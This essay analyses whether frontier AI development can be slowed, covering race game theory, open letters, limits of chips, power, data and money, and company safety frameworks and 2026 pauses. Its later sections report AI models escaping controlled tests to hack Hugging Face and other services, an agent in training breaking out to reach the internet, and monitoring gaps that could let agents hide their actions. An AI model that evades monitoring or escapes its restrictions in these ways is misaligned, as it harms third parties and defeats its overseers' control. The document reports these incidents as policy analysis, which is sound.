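The race argument holds if there is no danger or a 10% chance of catastrophe. Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

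Once q rises above 4/30, or about 13%, racing against a rival who holds back yields less than the 6 from mutual restraint. Neither developer then has a reason to race if it trusts the other to hold back. But racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, because it yields 4(1 − q) more than holding back, which is a gain unless catastrophe is certain. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

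With these payoffs, a developer should hold back if its confidence that the rival will do the same is greater than

4(1 − q) / 26q.

When q is 20%, it needs to be about 62% sure. When q is 50%, 15% is enough.

The 13% threshold has no special meaning because the numbers are invented. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 200 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to about 2%. But in real life too, step 3 of the argument depends on how dangerous the developers think racing is. Two companies that both think the risk is tiny will race even if they trust each other completely.

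*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result with a more realistic game. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable outcomes. Unlike in a one-off choice, each firm may also hold back now to avoid setting off a race later.

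### Where the game could mislead

The game assumes that two developers who both hold back do better than two who both race, even without any danger. People who think AI will cure diseases and make everyone richer may disagree. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs that fit their view. In each round, two players got 2 each if both chose the unsafe option, but only 1 each if both played safe. Unsafe play was a mistake for the pair only because it built up a risk of disaster over the whole game. Mutual safety became the better choice once that risk could exceed about 13%, which matches the threshold above only by coincidence. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices, so if companies behave like the players, the worry is that a developer in second place will do the same.

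A more serious problem is that real races involve more than two developers. Suppose a third developer will race whatever the other two do. The other two can then no longer prevent the danger by holding back. Even if their prizes stay the same, racing while the other holds back is now worth 4(1 − q) more to each of them than holding back too, however large the catastrophe is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same thing in a more general model. A catastrophe that hits everyone lowers each player's payoff by the same amount whatever that player decides, so it doesn't affect the decision. A worse catastrophe therefore deters no one, and more of the races that players rationally enter have a negative expected result. In the small game also, two racers at q = 20% lose 0.8 each on average, and neither can do better by stopping alone.

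The race argument is strongest if some developer will always refuse to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But most of these projects could not afford a frontier training run. If only a handful of companies can, far fewer developers have to trust one another, and anything that keeps their number small also makes restraint easier.

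Changing the prize would also help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers windfall clauses, which oblige the winner to share its gains. If the winner of the small game had to give just over 40% of its prize to the loser, holding back would be the better choice even against a racer, because the loser would receive more than the 4 it would get from racing. Developers would then not need to trust each other to hold back, but they would need to trust the winner of a race to superintelligence to pay.

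Amodei's other reply to the race argument is the "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that those companies then become much more interested in adopting the practice. This is plausible for practices that hurt a company much less than losing a good engineer would, such as publishing a risk report. It is less plausible for a six-month delay, which could lose a company its lead and billions of dollars in revenue. Amodei admits that commercial pressure towards the bottom is "very real" too.

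Companies also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. He also proposes letting outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, which would help rivals check that a promise was being kept. In the game, evaluators raise each developer's confidence in the other without changing the payoffs.

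### Inevitability can fulfil itself

When restraint and racing are both stable, predicting either one can help bring it about. If American officials say that China will never pause, American companies have less reason to hold back. Chinese officials who hear this and see the companies speeding up then have less reason to hold back too. One of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objections to racing is that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. A payoff table doesn't show this effect because it treats the rival's choice as given.

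The objection has limits. More hopeful talk won't change what countries do if both sides think the danger is small, and a country that trusts a rival who is secretly racing gets the worst result in the table. But the objection does mean that "they won't stop" is not a physical constraint like a shortage of electricity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, which is what the game predicts if they fear the danger enough and can check on one another.

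### Technologies that people have held back

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people often hold back valuable technologies. For example, from the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. Biologists also held back work on recombinant DNA, which involves splicing genes from one organism into another. They paused some experiments in 1974, then met at Asilomar in California the next year and replaced the pause with safety rules. This brake delayed some work and put conditions on the rest, and a large industry grew up afterwards.

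Genetic modification of people is a better comparison for AI because it might give a country a competitive advantage. Hardly any country has pursued it, even though no treaty binds them all to hold back. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of babies, China sent him to prison. But restraint was easier here than it would be with AI, because many people find genetically modifying humans repellent and a country would have to wait about 20 years to benefit from a genetically enhanced child.

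Grace also lists nuclear weapons, but they are a poor example. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere. They moved the tests underground and went on building warheads, so by the standard used here, the treaty changed how they worked but didn't make them build less. This is a problem for Grace's argument because nuclear weapons are the case most like the one Bessent has in mind, in which two powerful states each fear that the other will get ahead.

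These cases refute the idea that people always build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence that people could hold back AI, because AI looks far more profitable than most of the technologies on the list and an AI training run is harder to detect than an open-air nuclear explosion.

### What open letters achieved

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers didn't stop. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including well-known AI researchers.

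No leading developer announced a pause in response to the letter. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. When asked about the letter in April, OpenAI's Altman said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he didn't agree to a pause. If OpenAI had not planned to start sooner, the letter did not delay it.

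This is what we would expect if the race argument were right. A developer can sign a letter without giving anything up, so rivals have little reason to expect a signatory to hold back. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign this one in any case.

Amodei instead argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the request came too early, because nobody could have used a pause well in 2023. The models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now. He has a fair point about research on the models, but governments could have used six months in 2023 to start writing rules or working out how to verify an agreement.

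The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Because superintelligence didn't yet exist, no company had to cancel a training run to comply, which makes the statement's effect harder to measure. Neither the United States nor China has adopted such a ban.

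The appeals of September 2026 came from people who could act on them. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that after Amodei called for a slower pace, the heads of some of the other largest AI companies joined him. According to Lotz, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training that autumn and admitted that slowing down hurt them competitively. But OpenAI acted after one of its models had got around security controls to reach the internet, so the appeals alone did not cause its delay.

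## Limits of chips, electricity, data and money

A training run needs chips, electricity, data and money. A shortage of any of these delays the run or makes it smaller, even if nobody meant to slow it down.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year, given limits on power, chip manufacturing, data and the "latency wall" (delays inside the computation that limit how fast a run can go). Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030, and expected power to run short first, then chips. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a higher growth rate for frontier training compute, five times a year since 2020.

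### Five more years of the trend

The largest training run of publicly known size is that of xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Fivefold growth each year for five years would multiply this by 3,125, to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations in 2030.

The usual unit for counting AI chips is Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40% of that rate for nine months, one H100 does about 9.3 × 10²¹ operations. The 2030 run would therefore need about 170 million H100s, or fewer newer, faster chips.

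OpenAI's own figures are a useful guide to power use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the company had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity and the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, down from about 2 kilowatts in 2023. If the figure keeps falling by a quarter every year, it will be about 0.27 kilowatts in 2030. The cost estimate is based on the assumptions that an hour on an H100 costs $2 today and that chips' performance per dollar will keep rising by 49% a year, as it has since 2023.

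| Run | Operations | H100 equivalents, for nine months | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 54,000 | 0.06 GW | $0.7 billion |
| Epoch's 2024 estimate for 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 21 million | 6 GW | $40 billion |
| Five years at five times a year | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 170 million | 44 GW | $300 billion |

These figures are rough, and xAI actually used more chips for a shorter time. They also start from 2025, so if developers have kept to the trend in runs they haven't described, a run five years from now would be about ten times larger again.

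Even so, the last row is about eight times what Epoch thought would probably be possible. Reaching the middle row from Grok 4 by 2030 requires growth of only 3.3 times a year. So the 2024 study, which people often cite as evidence that scaling can continue, supports substantial further growth but not five more years at the present rate.

### Chips

The supply of chips is growing quickly, but not as quickly as the size of training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Output can jump when a new product arrives. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

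Training compute grew faster than the supply of chips partly because developers trained for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs had grown about 1.4 times a year, which accounted for roughly a third of the growth in training compute. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods, so a run of more than about nine months is usually not worthwhile. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6.

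The leading companies have also been taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it by about the middle of 2029. After that, either company could grow faster than the chip industry only by taking chips from the other.

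A single company attempting the largest training run in the table would reach the limit even sooner. If sales keep growing at the present rate, the world will have roughly 850 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2029, and the run would use a fifth of them. But developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI found that AI's power demand is split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. A company that divided its chips the same way would need about three-fifths of the world's AI chips.

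High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip's processor fast enough to keep it busy, is already in short supply. In April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expected the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* dates the start of the shortage to the previous six months. Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, is scarce too. These shortages have already pushed up the cost of renting AI chips, which rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

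These limits slow growth without ending it. A sudden halt would take something like a war. Amodei told Patel there was perhaps a 5% chance of events that would delay powerful AI by ten years, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories.

### Electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, puts their use at about 1,000 terawatt-hours by the end of the decade (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). This forecast is from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*), which assumes the policies that governments have announced.

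Power stations could generate a thousand terawatt-hours, which is only about 3% of the world's electricity. The difficulty is delivering enough power to one place in time. A data centre takes two or three years to build, but a high-voltage line or a new substation takes roughly twice as long (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Data centers and AI*). In several large markets, the announced data centres would together need more power than the whole local system supplies at its peak. Ninety-three large "AI factories", data centres designed for AI and now under construction, will need about 50 gigawatts, as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. The largest run in the table would need nearly that much by itself.

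The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stalled in grid connection queues worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. The IEA estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could let grids connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects fairly soon. For a data centre, flexible rules might mean getting a connection early in return for using less power when the grid is under strain.

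Some American developers are avoiding the queue for grid connections by building their own gas power plants. In April the IEA found that about a fifth of these projects had started clearing land or building. But power demand from AI computing swings sharply, and an off-grid plant needs spare capacity, so developers have to build 30% to 70% more capacity than they expect to use. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders rose 70% in 2025. The agency expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, which would help a few large sites much more than the industry as a whole.

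In April the IEA forecast that AI-focused data centres would use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If they also do about four times as much computation per unit of electricity by then, in line with OpenAI's record, their total computation would be about 13 times as large. That would be growth of 1.7 times a year, well below the present growth in chip sales, so either the IEA's forecast is too low or growth in chip sales will slow.

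Amodei was much more optimistic than the IEA. He told Patel early in 2026 that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts that year and that this was tripling annually, which would mean about 300 gigawatts in 2029. The IEA expects 120 gigawatts of new data centre capacity by 2030, by O'Sullivan's account, with more than three-quarters of it for AI. Its figure deserves more weight for the next few years, because the IEA tracks construction by satellite and knows how long substations take, while Amodei was extrapolating from a short trend in his head. Still, the IEA raised its forecast of data centre electricity use in 2030 from 950 terawatt-hours in April to 1,000 in November, which suggests that shortages are not shrinking the build-out.

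### Towns that say no

Local opposition adds to the delays. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion worth of data centres that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion worth from April to June 2025. Residents' objections include noise, water use and higher electricity bills.

When a government refuses to approve a data centre, developers often look for another way or another place to build. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against Project Blue, a large data centre linked to Amazon, and the developer then pursued the site without the city. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and many companies built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor.

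Delays also made up more of Data Center Watch's first total than refusals did. But a year's delay at one site can matter a lot to a developer racing its competitors, especially if it has already ordered the chips. Opposition would slow developers much more if it spread to whole states or countries, because they would have fewer places to build.

### Data

Pretraining relies on a finite supply of human-written text. According to the Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimated the stock of good public text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032.

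The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a more definite date. With N = D/20, the usual formula for compute becomes

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D².

Setting D to 300 trillion tokens gives 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, 54 times the compute of Grok 4. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a run would reach that size around the start of 2028. The largest run in the table would need about 2,300 trillion tokens, nearly eight times the stock.

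Developers run out of data sooner if they train smaller models for longer. At the K2 flagship's ratio of 640 tokens per parameter, a training run with less than twice Grok 4's compute would need all 300 trillion tokens.

Developers can delay running out of text by repeating it. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that a model learns almost as much from training on the same text up to four times as from training on new text. Four passes through 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a Chinchilla-style run of 4.3 × 10²⁹ operations, a size that the trend in training compute reaches in late 2029.

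Developers who run short of data can also use AI models to write more training text. A model uses about a third as much compute to write a token as to train on one, so having one model write all the training text for another of the same size would take about a third more compute than training on existing text. The synthetic text still has to be good enough to learn from. A program can check synthetic proofs and code and discard the bad ones, but it can't do the same for essays.

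Reinforcement learning depends more on tasks than on text. Developers can generate maths problems almost without limit, but experts have to design and mark tasks that give useful practice at running a small research group. A lack of data therefore probably won't stop training, but it leads developers to focus even more on subjects where work is easy to check.

### Why Amodei didn't buy more compute

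Developers have to order computing power a year or two before they use it, without knowing what their revenue will be. In the interview with Patel, Amodei said this made him cautious even though he expected a "country of geniuses" within a few years.

Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore commit to buying $1 trillion of computing a year for five years from then, or $5 trillion in total. But if revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would be $250 billion by the end of 2027, and the company's annual computing bill would be four times its revenue. Amodei said that even revenue of $800 billion would leave it bankrupt. A company could be right that AGI was coming and still go bankrupt because it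 arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

Patel objected that a real country of geniuses would justify spending $5 trillion on computing, since its members could start companies or do AI research if no customer wanted them. Amodei's caution looked to him like that of someone who thought AGI was further off. The objection has some force, but it works only if the geniuses can earn money almost at once. Amodei expects drug trials and office software to take time even once the geniuses exist, and the developer must pay for the chips every month in the meantime.

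Amodei also described how serving customers competes with research for compute. A company might pay $100 billion a year for compute and plan to use half for customers and half for research. If demand is higher than expected, it makes more profit but has less compute for research, and if demand is lower, it has plenty of compute for research but loses money. He added that research spending has diminishing returns. Raising it from $50 billion to $70 billion buys only 1.4 times the compute, which makes a model slightly better, so the money may do more good elsewhere.

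### The bills so far

Anthropic's recent results are close to his example. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported from a securities filing that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% the quarter before. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes.

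One more quarter of 47% growth would bring Anthropic's revenue to an annual rate of about $100 billion at the end of 2026, the level required for tenfold growth that year. But 47% a quarter compounds to only about 4.7 times a year. At that pace, the annual rate would reach roughly $470 billion at the end of 2027, not $1 trillion, and a company that had placed orders in expectation of $1 trillion in revenue would be in serious trouble.

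However, Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The commitments are manageable if revenue keeps multiplying, but not if it levels off.

Others are spending on a similar scale. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's Brockman testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent computing from xAI, a direct competitor. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast that data centre spending will rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028. If spending grows at that rate, about 45% a year, and chips keep improving at their present rate, the new computing power bought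 each year would be about 2.2 times the previous year's, slightly slower growth than now.

### Whether investors could force a slowdown

Technology companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits. The IEA says the sums are now too large for this, so construction depends on lenders and shareholders, and on how much they expect AI to earn. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend.

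In November investors were still willing to pay. Anthropic's first public sale of shares raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price rose 17% on the first day, to $97.17, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026) reports an 8.5% fall on the second day and puts the final amount raised at $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies. After that fall, the shares were still worth more than the $83 that the first buyers had paid.

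That money covers about an eighth of Anthropic's commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new shares, and investors can refuse. They are already wary of the industry's debts and its spending on data centres, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). One bad year for revenue could make raising money much more expensive for every developer at once, so money is the limit most likely to take effect suddenly.

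A crash would leave intact what developers had already built. If a company went bankrupt, its creditors would want the chips used, and a richer rival could rent them cheaply. New construction would fall most, so frontier training might not slow until a year or two later. Companies with other sources of profit, such as Google, would probably lose least.

Even without a crash, the present rate of growth in compute would eventually become unaffordable. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can't grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require total spending to more than double annually. Allowing for better chips, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is more than a seventh of today's world economy. Amodei thinks AI might raise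 economic growth to 10% or 20% a year, but not to the 300% that would let compute keep growing as it does now.

### Efficiency and a slower trend

Better chips are not nearly enough by themselves to make up for scarce resources, although optimists expect efficiency gains to do so. The calculations above already allow for better chips. With a fixed budget and 49% more performance per dollar each year, a developer needs about four years to get the fivefold increase in computing power that it now gets in one.

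So far, developers have also responded to cheaper, more efficient computing by doing more of it. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, because more people used AI and reasoning and agent work can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple question.

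METR estimates that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in compute, so better algorithms might keep models improving quickly even if compute grew slowly. But researchers need chips to test new methods, and some methods help only in large runs, so a compute shortage would also hold back some of the efficiency gains.

Growth in training compute will most likely slow between 2027 and 2029, from five times a year to perhaps two or three. Epoch AI expects no "wall" even if spending stops rising, because companies would keep adding chips to those they have and the chips would keep improving. Scarcity would also limit the largest training runs to a handful of companies and lead developers to build data centres wherever they can get power soonest.

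How much the slowdown matters depends on how much compute AGI needs. If it needs a thousand times as much as Grok 4, compute growing fivefold a year would reach that level in a little over four years. Growth of 2.5 times a year would take seven and a half years, and the 1.7 times a year implied by the IEA's electricity forecast would take about 13.

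## Pauses that companies impose on themselves

A developer with enough chips, power and money can still choose to pause. The leading companies have published rules for when they would pause, and some of them did pause in 2026. OpenAI is the best case to study because it gave dates and some figures.

### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally shared the same idea. The company describes something dangerous that a future model might be able to do, called a capability threshold, and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule that out, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going on.

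GPT-6 Astra went through all of these steps. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems by itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also counts a model as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on these systems when given only a goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, because it could do harm before any customer has used it.

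On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at this level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development at that point, before it had proof. Astra then got a perfect score on an existing benchmark, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious software flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol had. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was over the threshold.

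One safeguard was training Astra to refuse to help with attacks. In tests where people or programs tried to trick it into helping, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added software that watches for misuse, and gave only a small group of testers access to the strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI, which had also written the threshold and run the tests, judged that together these measures "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

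A framework like this delays a model only if the safeguards take longer than the model does:

delay = max(0, date the safeguards are ready − date the model would otherwise be ready).

A release that comes out on time therefore doesn't prove that a framework has failed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons such as pathogens. The protections were ready on launch day, so there was no visible delay. But a company can also shorten a delay by weakening its own safety requirements.

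### Clauses for when rivals don't follow

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor didn't match them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment and to stay more protective than the rival. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic wrote that if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that it would then be adding little to the danger. Anthropic said it would also tell the public how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

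The reasoning is sound for a single company, because withholding a second dangerous model protects few people if one is already on sale. But if every company has such a clause, one careless developer can free all the others from their promises.

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026 but did not remove it. Its 2023 policy had committed it to stop training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company "dialed back that language in February". The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps a commitment to delay, but mainly for when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

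A promise to wait only when ahead is much easier to keep, but it is worth less. A company is most tempted to cut corners when it is level with its rivals or behind them, and the new wording doesn't cover those cases.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI didn't name. Astra was not one of the models involved. OpenAI also found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service in which models run code during training, and then restored it with much tighter restrictions.

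OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued, and some other research had resumed under the new restrictions.

OpenAI used the time partly to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at each token it writes and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. After the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

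According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the version about to go on sale did not depend on it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying subscribers within days. Axios reported that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, which suggests that the paused run was even larger.

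Then, on 20 September, an agent in training got past its restrictions and reached the internet. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, relays OpenAI's account that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. The harm was small, but the agent had tried to escape even though its training already penalised this.

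OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models. It was the company's second halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again. Customers could still use ChatGPT as normal.

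During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also barred its most advanced models from the internet during training.

### How much later anything was

The pauses were real, but the delays were short. Nobody outside OpenAI knows its original schedule, so the dates give only upper limits:

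| Work | When it went ahead | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks after it stopped | About 2 weeks, plus time lost to the new restrictions |
| Largest reinforcement learning run | 28 August | 39 days, counting from 20 July |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 45 days from 20 July, or 27 from the finding of 7 August |
| Training of the latest models, autumn | 1 October | 11 days from the incident, or 6 from the announcement |

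The limit for Astra's release is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have released the model on 20 July. OpenAI confirms only that it delayed "parts" of Astra's development and release.

The largest run may have lost more time than the table shows. *北京商报* reports that OpenAI decided to begin a new run with more alignment training instead of restarting the one in which the September escape happened. If the abandoned run was the large one from 28 August, the company discarded about three weeks of work, and the new run started up to 73 days after the July restrictions began. That would be the largest loss from any of these incidents.

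METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if all of OpenAI's progress had slipped by 39 days, its best model's horizon on any given date would have been about a fifth shorter. That delay would have mattered to a rival two months behind, but it would make little difference to a forecast of the year AGI arrives.

Not all of OpenAI's progress slipped, though. OpenAI published figures on how it used its chips in the week after 7 August, when new restrictions applied to Astra. The computing given to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but the computing given to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that about 25 of every 100 chips doing this work had been training Astra-class models. About 15 of those 25 stopped, and about 13 of the 15 moved to other models, so the total fell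 by only about 2%.

In July, by contrast, the total compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning dropped sharply when it shut down the code-running service. Restricting one model had mostly changed what the chips were used for. But every run relied on this service, so nobody could simply move the work to another model, and many chips were used less. A pause meant to slow the field would have to be more like the July shutdown.

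Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that OpenAI had moved a lot of the redirected computing to alignment research and monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, a developer that monitors at this rate can do about 17% less of the monitored work. This slows the developer slightly, and the slowdown continues after a pause ends.

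### Whether the tests would notice

A framework can slow a company only if the company's tests detect the danger. OpenAI's tests found that Astra had crossed a threshold the company had written down in advance. The July incident, which happened during testing of other models, was much less reassuring, because OpenAI learned that its monitoring had gaps only after models had broken into other people's systems. The company concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the document just as its models were reaching the thresholds in it, most of which date from 2023.

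A company that rewrites its rules at that moment could lower the standard it has to meet. The changes OpenAI announced in August tighten its rules by adding safeguards to earlier stages of training and covering more kinds of work. But a company able to change its rules in two weeks could also loosen them that quickly.

In October, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's tests, titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means a model pursuing something its developer doesn't want. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for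 confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that METR had seen, but that Anthropic withheld from the public version, suggested that the monitoring was weaker than it looked.

A low-risk verdict based on the models' limited capabilities won't hold indefinitely, because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. Each improvement removes some of what made them safe. If the tests can't detect the change, the company will continue in good faith past the point where its own policy would have required it to act.

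Outsiders have found gaps at OpenAI too. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, ran a pilot review there earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers had not verified this.

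### Pressure from inside

Three days after Astra's release, OpenAI published Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", meaning minimum standards that a company has to meet before it continues.

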